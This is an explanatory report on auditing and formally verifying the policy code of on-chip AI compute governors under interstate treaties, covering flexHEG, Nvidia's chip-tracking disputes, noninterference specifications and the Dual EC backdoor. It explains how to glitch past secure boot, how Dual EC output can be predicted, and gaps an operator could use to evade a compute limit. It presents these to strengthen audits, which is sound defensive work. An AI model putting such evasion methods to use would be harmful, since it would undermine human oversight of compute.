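# Auditing and formally verifying the policy code of on-chip AI governors for hidden functions

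## What an on-chip governor is, and what each side fears from its code

An on-chip governor is a small processor that sits inside or beside an AI chip and enforces or certifies rules about how the chip's owner uses it. Researchers have proposed governors mainly for agreements between states that do not trust each other. Two rivals might agree, for instance, not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Neither would want the other's inspectors in its data centres, because they would learn commercial and military secrets. A governor could monitor each chip and report only whether the owner had kept the rule.

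The operator is the state or company that owns and runs the governed chips. The counterpart is the rival state that relies on the governor to hold the operator to the agreement. Under a treaty between two AI powers, each state would be the operator of its own chips and the counterpart for the other's.

A governor is mostly software, and its program determines what it records, what it reports and whether it can stop the chip. Whoever writes or installs that program could include a hidden function, meaning any behaviour that the agreed rules do not permit, through sabotage or by mistake. A hidden function can wreck the agreement in either case, so each state needs a way to check the program without trusting the other.

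### The machinery underneath

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a huge number of an AI model's calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, at the same time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the dominant maker. Developers train large models on thousands of accelerators linked by a fast network and measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP).

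An accelerator also contains small control processors that manage power, memory and start-up. They run programs called firmware, which owners seldom see and usually cannot change. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite a report that each Nvidia GPU carries between 10 and 40 such control cores. Some of these cores power a component that, in a description they quote, "has full access to everything in the GPU". AI chips therefore already contain small processors with deep access, and a treaty would give a rival state a stake in what such a processor does.

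Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the chip executes. An auditor who has read every line of the source has therefore not read the instructions the chip will run.

Hash functions and digital signatures help tie the two together. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Two governments can therefore confirm that they hold the same binary by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters. To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key computes a signature over the file's hash, which anyone with the matching public key can check.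 A valid signature establishes that the key holder approved exactly these bits. It doesn't show what the bits do, since a company can sign malicious firmware as easily as legitimate firmware.

When a chip with secure boot starts, a short program in permanent memory checks the firmware's signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip, and halts the start-up if the check fails. Many chips also have rollback protection, which rejects any firmware version below a minimum stored in secure memory, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual physical attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On an unprotected chip, this makes the check pass when it should fail. Designers can defend against the attack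 by repeating the check several times and comparing the results.

### The flexHEG design

The best-known public design for a governor is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a series of reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. The governor, which they call a "guarantee processor", sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can read all the data and instructions that pass in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and detects physical tampering. If someone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys. The owners can also configure it to blow microscopic fuses that permanently destroy the AI chip.

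To check a rule limiting training compute, each governor counts the operations that its own chip performs for a given model. The governors exchange their counts over encrypted and authenticated links, add them up, and sign a single statement that the model took fewer than the agreed number of FLOP. The counterpart checks the signature and learns nothing else, not even the exact total. Here the governor only verifies compliance, but the same processor can also enforce the limit by blocking a run that would break it. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

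The governor could sit in several places, and the choice affects how well outsiders can check it. Attackers would find it very hard to alter the signals of a governor on the accelerator's own die, but only the chip's manufacturer can put one there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips governed this way would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ungoverned ones in frontier AI work, from the day the manufacturer starts. Another company could supply a governor that replaces the network card and sits on the data path between machines. A plug-in server-management module would be easier still to swap, but it lies off the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings. New firmware for the control processors already in the chip would be among the quickest routes, but auditors could not see the inner workings of the proprietary chip. Petrie and Aarne favour a dedicated processor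 where auditing matters, because it can be small, simple and open source without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, three of which concern backdoors. The system must contain no backdoor for secret surveillance or control, and no intentional security flaw that would let insiders get around the guarantees. Third parties must also be able to verify that the system operates as expected. This last goal matters most, since without it outsiders would have to take the other two on trust. Petrie and Aarne suggest some ways to meet it, such as publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips, but they present these as options for further research.

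### Two opposed fears

The operator fears that the governor, a processor that reads everything entering and leaving the chip, could copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and send them abroad. Because the governor can block forbidden runs, it can also block permitted ones. In this report, a kill switch is a hidden function that lets someone stop compliant use of the chip. A rival with a kill switch could idle the operator's data centres during a crisis.

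The counterpart has the opposite worry, that the governor does too little. The operator keeps the chips in its own buildings and may have written or installed some of the code. A bypass could be as small as a counter that skips one type of arithmetic instruction, or a secret message that makes the governor sign a clean report no matter what the chip has done.

A safeguard against what one side fears can make what the other side fears more likely. Suppose a governor loses contact with the outside and cannot tell whether its rules are current. If it stops the chip, anyone who can cut the connection can shut down the operator's chips. If it lets the chip run, the operator can cut the connection itself to escape the rules. Petrie and colleagues favor the counterpart here, suggesting that governors might have to install a firmware update at regular intervals, say every three months, or else block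 the chip. Whoever must sign the update could then halt the operator's chips by not signing it.

That power is described in the published design, so it is not a hidden function, and the parties could negotiate over who signs and what happens if someone refuses. But it is still a power to stop compliant chips, and no audit of the code would show whether a signatory would ever use it. Petrie and colleagues side with the operator on the enclosure. They keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

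The trade-off also applies to hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting governors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs on the device, which would make it harder for one dishonest supplier to plant a bypass. They concede in a footnote that adding processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the chip.

### From the negotiated rule to the running chip

A rule passes through several forms between the negotiating table and the data centre. A hidden function can enter at any of them.

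| Form | What it is | How a hidden function could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rule | The wording of the agreement | Diplomats leave a term such as "training run" loose, and one side writes its own reading into the code |
| Specification | A precise, machine-readable statement of what the governor must do and may do | The drafters list the governor's duties and forget to exclude everything else |
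| Source code | The program as people write and read it | A programmer plants a flaw that looks like an honest mistake |
| Binary | The machine instructions that the compiler produces | A corrupted compiler adds instructions that appear nowhere in the source |
| Signed image | The binary, packaged with the signature that secure boot checks | A key holder signs a different binary from the one the parties examined |
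| Running chip | What the governor executes in the data centre | An attacker glitches past the signature check, or a factory alters the circuit so that sound code misbehaves |

Checking the software in one form gives little assurance about the next. Even if the source code passes a flawless review, the binary may have been tampered with, and a perfect binary is no help if the chip loads something else. The policy code, the part of the software that encodes the negotiated rules, may be quite short, but it is exposed to every weakness in the steps that turn it into what the chip runs.

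### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

No treaty governor has yet faced a hostile audit. The nearest real case is a dispute over ordinary commercial chips, in which China was the worried operator.

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market. Washington restricted its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the chip and to provide supporting documents. TRT World (2025) reported that the regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The passages in the report name no expert, circuit or piece of firmware.

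Qian (2025), in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*, reported that Nvidia immediately replied that its products have no backdoors allowing remote access or control. In a longer response on its website, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a hard-wired kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

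Nvidia had sales to protect, but the engineering point is valid regardless, and it applies to an openly negotiated governor as well as to a secret backdoor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, raises the same objection to flexHEG, that everything depends on one enclosed processor, even though that processor is easier to harden than thousands of scattered circuits.

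The denial could not settle the matter because Nvidia's chips run closed firmware, and Chinese customers cannot independently confirm what is in it. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

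Late in 2025 Nvidia built a way to locate its chips. TRT World described it as optional software that uses the security functions of recent GPUs and measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. In December Nvidia announced the monitoring service that includes this software. Nvidia called the service opt-in and customer-installed, said the software could only read data and not change a GPU's settings, and repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off GPUs it found in China.

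The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, gives an auditor only part of what they need. An open-source program on the customer's servers collects the data. The service also performs attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement of the code it has loaded. According to Nvidia, the GPU signs measurements of its own configuration with certificates rooted in Nvidia's keys. A server run by Nvidia then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. This can show a customer that a chip runs the firmware Nvidia released, but not whether that firmware holds a hidden function, which was the question Beijing had raised.

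On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the software itself had to change. Nvidia changed who must run it and who receives the results, and an audit of the code a year earlier would not have caught either change. A treaty specification would have to set out who must run the software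 and who receives its results.

Congress was moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some means of checking whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The approved version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

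By early December the Act was close to passage. The Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, and Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the final text with minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, but they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

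The Act would reveal where chips are but would not let anyone disable them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of its sponsors, wants to go further. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review he will introduce a bill next year requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. That would give the United States a remote veto, close to what Beijing had accused Nvidia of building. The requirement would be public, which answers the charge of secrecy, but a Chinese operator would have little reason to find it more acceptable.

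### How much of a governor exists

Fleet Intelligence is in large-scale use, but it falls well short of a treaty governor because it runs on the customer's own servers, cannot stop a chip, and sends its reports to the hardware's manufacturer. No publicly known device meets the flexHEG goals.

Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation, which the compute-limit rule needs, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The survey adopts an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough to matter. The ratings are based on published work, so a classified programme could be further along. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

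Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful and wanted deployment by 2027, but their own figures make that date very hard to meet for a governor on the accelerator's die. Their short estimate is 3.7 years, which runs from their April 2025 report to the end of 2028. That is why they write so much about parts that others could add to existing machines.

Some parts of the design already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that infers what an accelerator is doing from high-resolution measurements of its power draw. They also count four commercial devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest US government rating for tamper-responsive enclosures, but say it is unclear how well these would withstand an attack by a state. They list a trustworthy guarantee processor, the part whose code the two sides would have to audit, among the projects still to be done.

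## Specifying what the governor may do and excluding everything else

Before anyone can audit a governor's code, the two states have to settle what the code should do. A treaty can simply forbid more than 10^26 operations, but a program has to handle every case that comes up, and an auditor who finds an odd behaviour needs a written specification to settle whether it is a violation. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted to keep a system's requirements strictly separate from any description of the system itself, and they expected the requirements to be very simple in most cases. For a compute limit, three clauses are enough to start with.

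### A compute limit in three clauses

Suppose a treaty allows a state 10^26 operations across 25,000 governed chips. An even split gives each chip 4 × 10^21 operations. The governor counts in units of 10^12 operations, so each chip has a limit, L, of 4,000,000,000 units. The governor keeps a counter, c, which starts at zero and records how many units its chip has used. When the chip receives a job of size n, the governor outputs "allow" or "refuse" and updates c.

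The specification is a statement about whole numbers:

- Decision clause: the governor allows the job if and only if c + n ≤ L.
- Counter clause: if the governor allows the job, c becomes c + n. Otherwise c stays the same.
- Silence clause: the governor writes nothing except c and sends nothing except its answer.

In "if and only if", the "only if" part means that the governor never allows a job that would take the counter past L, which matters to the counterpart. The "if" part means that it never refuses a job that fits, which matters to the operator. When c is 3,999,999,990, the governor must allow a job of size 10 and refuse one of size 11.

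The treaty limit follows from these clauses. The counter starts at 0. The decision clause allows a job only if the new total is at or below L, and a refused job leaves the total unchanged. So the counter can never pass L, however many jobs the operator submits, and 25,000 chips together can never pass 25,000 × L units, which is 10^26 operations.

Each hidden function that the two sides fear breaks a particular part of the specification.

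| Hidden function | What the governor does | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Allows a job although c + n > L | "Only if" in the decision clause |
| Undercounting (a slower bypass) | Allows a job but adds less than n to c | Counter clause |
| Kill switch | Refuses a job although c + n ≤ L | "If" in the decision clause |
| Overcounting (a slower kill switch) | Adds more than n to c, or adds to c after refusing, and so uses up the operator's allowance | Counter clause |
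| Data collection | Stores or sends something about the workload | Silence clause |

The clauses cover every value of c and n, so a single exception violates them. A competent saboteur would hide a kill switch behind a rare trigger, perhaps one that fires only when n is exactly 1,234,567,891. A tester who tried a million job sizes at random would have about a one in 4,000 chance of hitting that number. To rule out such a trigger under the specification, an auditor would have to show that the code gives the right answer for every n. The specification sets this requirement but doesn't find the trigger.

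### Why a limit alone is not enough

The specification needs both halves of the decision clause, that the counter never exceeds the treaty limit L and that the governor never refuses a job that fits. A governor that refuses every job satisfies the first half, because its counter stays at zero. So does a governor that behaves normally until a rival sends a secret message and then refuses everything. A correct proof that the counter never exceeds L therefore doesn't rule out a kill switch. The second half alone is also inadequate, because a governor that allows every job satisfies it.

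Even the full decision clause, if read as a condition on each answer, does not constrain a governor that never answers. A chip that never gets an answer stays idle, just as if it had been refused permission.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain the standard distinction behind this gap. A safety property rules out a bad event that an observer could detect in finite time and nothing later could undo, such as the counter passing L. A liveness property requires that a good event eventually happens. For example, "guaranteed service" requires that every request eventually gets a response.

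Guaranteed service is too weak for a treaty, because an operator whose chip has waited a month for an answer can't show a violation when the answer might still come. If the governor must instead answer each request within a fixed time, such as one millisecond, the operator can record a missed deadline and complain about it.

The drafters would also have to choose whether to limit the time for each answer or only the average. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a system can keep its mean response time over all runs below one second even if a few responses take far longer. Under a limit on the average, a governor could answer almost every request immediately and stall the one training run that its saboteur cares about. The operator should therefore require a maximum time for every answer.

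### Comparing two runs

In the small example, c and n determine the answer, so a governor that satisfies all three clauses reveals nothing about the operator's models through its answers beyond what follows from c and n. Real governors would send richer messages. A signed certificate might carry a serial number, and if the specification permits any serial number, a governor with a hidden function could copy 32 bits of the model's weights into each one. The silence clause doesn't prevent this, because the certificate is a permitted message. An auditor couldn't detect the leak by reading certificates either, since a serial number that contains weights looks as valid as any other.

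Catching this kind of leak requires checking whether a different secret would have produced a different output. Goguen and Meseguer based their notion of noninterference on that idea. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see. Formally, deleting the first group's commands from any sequence and running the rest must not change the second group's output. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference later became the formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classification.

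Deletion is awkward for a governor, which has nothing to count if we delete the workload. It is easier to compare two workloads. Let public(t) stand for everything in a run t that the governor may legitimately respond to, here the starting counter and the sequence of job sizes. Let outputs(t) stand for everything the governor writes or sends during the run. The clause is then:

For all runs t and t′: if public(t) = public(t′), then outputs(t) = outputs(t′).

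Two runs of the governor that differ only in secret workload data must produce identical outputs. If the operator trains on medical records in one run and satellite images in the other, with the same job sizes, no one reading the governor's outputs should be able to tell which was which. The dishonest serial numbers fail this test because different weights would produce different numbers.

The formula adapts a condition that Clarkson and Schneider call observational determinism. They describe a system as the set of all its possible runs, each recorded as a sequence of states called a trace. The decision clause is a trace property, meaning that an auditor can check each trace on its own. No single trace can violate the two-run clause, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on the other traces. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Mathematically,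 a trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, with one set for each system that the requirement permits.

A log of the governor's past behaviour, however complete, cannot establish that it keeps the workload secret, because the log does not record what the governor would have done with other data. A verifier can still try to prove the clause, because any violation shows up in some pair of runs. The verifier joins two copies of the program, gives them the same public inputs and different secrets, and tries to prove that their outputs never differ. Clarkson and Schneider describe this technique, known as self-composition, and show that it turns the two-run requirement into an ordinary safety property of the combined program. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages since devised for stating such requirements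 and methods for checking them automatically.

Engineers have already applied the idea to hardware that a governor might use. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip that checks a machine's firmware at start-up. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes how Andres Meza and colleagues tested its one-time programmable memory controller, which guards data used for secure boot and attestation. They stated their requirements as noninterference and used a tool that tracks information flow during simulation. They reported a potential leak and proposed a repair, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch. The result is encouraging, but a simulation covers only the runs that engineers choose.

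Strict noninterference would forbid the governor from doing its job, because a certificate that the operator kept within the limit must depend on the workload to be useful. The specification must permit that one dependence and no other. Goguen and Meseguer preferred to state precisely what a trusted part of a system may do, because they thought the common practice of exempting it from the security policy was unnecessarily dangerous. For a governor, the specification might allow a certificate to reveal only whether the total is at or below the treaty limit.

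Even a narrow exception can reveal more than the drafters intended. If the counterpart could choose a new threshold for each certificate, 32 certificates would be enough to reveal a chip's exact count, for any count up to four billion, because each yes or no can halve the remaining range. Goguen and Meseguer warn that their approach doesn't deal with secrets that people infer from information they are entitled to have. The specification would therefore have to fix the threshold and limit how often the governor issues certificates.

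### Dalrymple's requirements as clauses

The compute limit covers one rule on one chip. In the talk *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), the computer scientist David Dalrymple set out the broader requirements that in his view define the design. He organised them around three standard security terms. Confidentiality means that nobody can read your data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from computing. Dalrymple wants the owner to be able to trust the governor to protect confidentiality and integrity, and the governing authority to be able to trust it to restrict availability. The table restates each requirement as a possible specification clause.

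| Requirement | Clause |
|---|---|
| The owner's data stay confidential | Two runs that differ only in secret workload data give identical outputs, except that a certificate may report whether the operator kept the limit |
| The owner's data stay intact | The governor never alters the data or results of a job it allows |
| The governor works in isolation | The governor makes every decision correctly even if no message ever leaves the site |
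| The authority can restrict computation | The governor allows a job only if the current policy permits it, whatever the operator sends. A chip that someone has broken into allows nothing and yields no data |
| There is no secret shutdown lever | If the disclosed policy permits a job, the governor allows it before the deadline |
| The parties can change the policy | The governor installs a new policy if and only if the current quorum has signed it and no earlier commitment rules it out |
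| The system scales | The cost and delay per chip stay below a fixed ceiling, however many chips work together |
| The cryptography lasts | The governor can check signatures that a quantum computer could not forge |

Dalrymple wants every core function to work behind a data diode, a device that physically lets data in but not out. This isolation requirement excludes some designs that might seem harmless, such as Nvidia's location software, which relies on replies from the chip. Dalrymple suggests that satellites could instead broadcast authenticated signals, which a chip could use to work out its position without replying. The diode would also block the easiest route for getting stolen data out, even if the governor's code had hidden functions. A certificate could still reach the counterpart, since Petrie and Aarne would let the governor give it to the chip's owner, who then decides whether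 to pass it on.

The hardest requirement on Dalrymple's list is that the owner's protections hold regardless of any future firmware update. An audit of the current code can't guarantee this if an update may replace all of it. One solution is to divide the governor into a fixed core, which handles every input and output, and a policy that can only choose between "allow" and "refuse". The core would then protect the owner's data under every policy the parties could install, including a malicious one.

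In the compute-limit example, a hostile quorum could stop every chip with an update that changes only L, by setting it to zero. Dalrymple proposes that updates be able to restrict future policies in ways no later quorum can undo, so that the parties can make credible commitments. They could agree, for instance, that L never falls below 3,000,000,000, which would protect the operator, and never rises above 5,000,000,000, which would protect the counterpart.

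Two points in the talk would need further negotiation. Dalrymple suggests that policies might change as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency, but he doesn't say what a governor should do if the updates stop arriving. The specification would have to cover that case. He also allows policies to include confidential data, such as material for testing whether a model has dangerous hacking skills. This weakens the clause against secret levers, because an operator can't check that a refusal was justified if part of the reason is secret. The drafters would need to limit which jobs a confidential test can block.

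### Auditing the specification itself

Everything so far assumes that the specification is right. An auditor can show that a program matches its specification without showing that the specification matches what the states agreed to. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: finding out what security a community needs, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model satisfies the requirement. They noted that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

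Still, a precise specification is much easier to audit than a paragraph of treaty language. In *Security Requirements Specifications*, Rushby prefers to write security requirements formally because software tools can then examine the requirements themselves. For the compute limit, an auditor could use a tool to check whether any combination of c and n leaves the answer undecided, or whether a governor that refuses everything would satisfy the specification. Rushby also emphasises that the people who own the problem must be able to understand the result. This is especially important for a treaty, because its negotiators are unlikely to be trained in formal logic.

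A tool can test only what someone thinks to ask, and omissions are easy to miss. The three clauses of the compute limit leave out at least five things that an operator could exploit, even though they look complete.

- Rounding. The clauses count whole units of 10^12 operations. If the governor rounds down, a job of 9 × 10^11 operations has size zero, and an operator who cuts a training run into such pieces never moves the counter. The specification has to require rounding up.
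- Simultaneous jobs. Suppose the counter stands 10 units below L and two jobs of size 8 arrive together. If the governor checks both before updating c, it allows both, and the chip ends up 6 units over the limit. The specification must require the governor to finish one request before it starts the next.
- The meaning of n. The clauses connect the answer to the number n, but nothing connects n to the work that the chip then performs. An operator who declares a small job and runs a large one breaks no clause.
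- Restarts. The counter starts at zero, and the clauses don't rule out starting it again. If c returns to zero whenever the power fails, the limit lasts only until the operator pulls the plug.
- The number of chips. The total of 10^26 depends on there being 25,000 chips. With 30,000 governed chips, each obeying its specification, the operator could reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations. No code on any single chip can enforce that number, so the treaty needs a register of chips as well.

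The clauses also treat c and n as whole numbers of any size, but a chip stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and this mismatch can produce a bypass. A specification can miss some of the governor's outputs too. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their model captures everything the system sends to its users, and they say they don't try to describe information that people obtain by other means. If a specification defines "outputs" as the governor's messages, a proof of noninterference wouldn't cover leaks through the timing of those messages.

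A specification can also mention a behaviour but leave it undefined, which is subtler and arguably more dangerous. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule about which. An observer of such a system learns nothing for certain from any output, since either value could have appeared whatever the secret was. But a program that always outputs the secret bit also meets the specification by the usual standard, because each of its outputs is permitted, and it gives away the secret every time.

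Programmers often leave such choices open to avoid deciding details too early. The usual way to prove that a program implements a specification, called refinement, shows that the program does nothing the specification forbids, so any way of settling an open choice passes. The free serial number on the certificate is one such choice.

The two-run clause, unlike some other definitions of secrecy, still holds after refinement. If every pair of runs in a set agrees, so does every pair in a smaller set, which means that settling more details can't introduce a leak. Those other definitions allow random-looking outputs as long as enough different runs could have produced them, and a program that drops some of those runs may no longer qualify. A treaty should therefore use the stricter two-run clause and settle every choice that affects an output. For example, the serial number could count up from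 one.

### A backdoor in a public standard

A specification for a real governor would refer to public standards for encryption, signatures and random numbers, and the parties would inherit any flaw in them. The best-documented example of a flawed standard is Dual_EC_DRBG, usually called Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in June 2006.

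Computers usually stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers that should be impossible to predict. Some become secret keys, and ordinary security protocols send others in the open. A governor needs such numbers too, and the ideal guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe includes a secure random number generator. If a rival could predict the stream, it could work out the governor's keys.

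Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find the number that turns one given point into another. The generator holds a secret number, s. It computes sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate, 240 of 256 bits on the most common curve. It then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next secret number.

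Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains how someone who chose the points P and Q could predict the output. Suppose the designer knows a number d such that P = dQ. The designer sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. About half of these correspond to real points on the curve, and one of them is sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, which yields the generator's next secret number. The designer checks each candidate against the next piece of output. About 32 bytes of output are enough to find the right candidate and predict everything that follows.

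Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, announced the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, note that the standard gives Q as a constant without stating how it was derived. Shumow and Ferguson showed that whoever generated Q could have kept the secret number, but they could not show that anyone knew it.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an October 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST, one of the standard's editors, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could have been generated in another way, but that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The other method would have made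 it much harder for the designers to know the secret number.

NIST kept the algorithm after the 2007 announcement, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. The standard described how to generate new points verifiably but discouraged using them, and the government certified Dual EC implementations only if they used the original, suspect points. Bernstein and colleagues found Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries, including one from RSA Security that used it by default. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default.

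International adoption provided no protection either. By 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved a draft standard on random numbers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same points. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005.

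In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified NSA documents that appeared to confirm the backdoor. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month, and NIST (2014) announced its removal from the draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), came out more than ten years after Kelsey's email. Bernstein and colleagues regard the affair as strong evidence of a deliberate campaign by the NSA, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the agency's role as a matter of speculation.

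None of the clauses discussed above would have exposed the flaw. A program that implements Dual EC exactly as published matches its specification, even though it contains the backdoor. The two-run test doesn't help, because the output of every generator of this kind depends on a secret starting value, so a sound generator fails the test too. A sound generator differs from Dual EC in how hard it is for an outsider to work back from the output to the secret, which cryptographers have to judge.

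Aarne and Petrie propose a detailed international review in which the designers must justify each choice, and they expect that very suspicious states might insist on designing the system jointly from the beginning. This seems right, but the history of Dual EC suggests that asking for reasons won't be enough, because its designers did offer reasons. Johnson defended the algorithm's slowness in his presentation by claiming that it gave "increased assurance", and the NSA explained that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Kelsey wrote in the notes to one draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, the NSA's own specialists. A state can't properly review its rival's proposals if it relies on the rival's cryptographers to assess them.

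A treaty could set a stricter rule for constants by requiring each one to come with a derivation that both sides can repeat. For example, the parties could each contribute part of a public seed and compute Q from it by a published procedure, so that neither would know a number linking Q to P. Under this rule, an answer like the one the NSA gave about its points would be grounds for rejecting the constant.

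## An open reference implementation small enough to audit

Once two states have agreed on a specification, they need a program to check against it. The reference implementation is the published source code that both states accept as the governor's program. Publishing it helps only if reviewers can read all of it, and careful review is slow.

In 2023 Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source security component for data-centre chips. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023, *Caliptra Security Assessment*). The firmware contained hundreds of passages that the compiler could not check for memory errors. The consultants did not have time to read them all and concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside. Treaty reviewers could not safely skip the rest, because a saboteur can choose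 where to hide a flaw.

### Why a separate processor is easier to audit

If the governor ran on an accelerator's existing control cores, auditors would have to examine a proprietary chip too, because what firmware does depends on the circuits it controls. Those circuits are designed for speed and are seldom easy to follow. Petrie and Aarne point out that performance matters less in a dedicated governor, so its designers can choose the simpler option more often.

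If the governor sits on the only path into and out of the accelerator, a position that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, it can treat the accelerator as a black box. Auditors then need to understand the data going in and out, and can largely ignore what happens inside.

A governor in this position has to be fast. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links of one Nvidia H100, about 900 gigabytes a second, would take the equivalent of 3% of the chip's computing power. They also want the governor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on a newer Blackwell GPU, to check that the accelerator reports its work accurately. A processor that can do all this is no longer tiny, so they propose letting the governor read a simple buffer on the data path and control the encryption hardware, while other circuits handle the high-speed traffic. Auditors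 would still have to examine the encryption hardware, but it does one well-defined job.

### Three open projects to start from

Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 as open projects that a governor might build on. These would supply underlying functions such as secure start-up, key storage and separation between programs, but none of them meters computation or enforces a treaty rule.

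OpenTitan is a complete chip that serves as a root of trust, the component a machine relies on to check its other code. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale after seven years of development, and that Google expected to install it in its own data centres later that year. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the chip, but anyone may manufacture the design.

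OpenTitan's hardware design is large. *RTLocating* (2026), which used it to test a tool for finding where to edit hardware code, counted 237,796 lines across 37 hardware blocks. The first program the chip runs is much smaller. According to OpenTitan, it fits in 32 kilobytes of permanent memory and checks the next program's signature before starting it.

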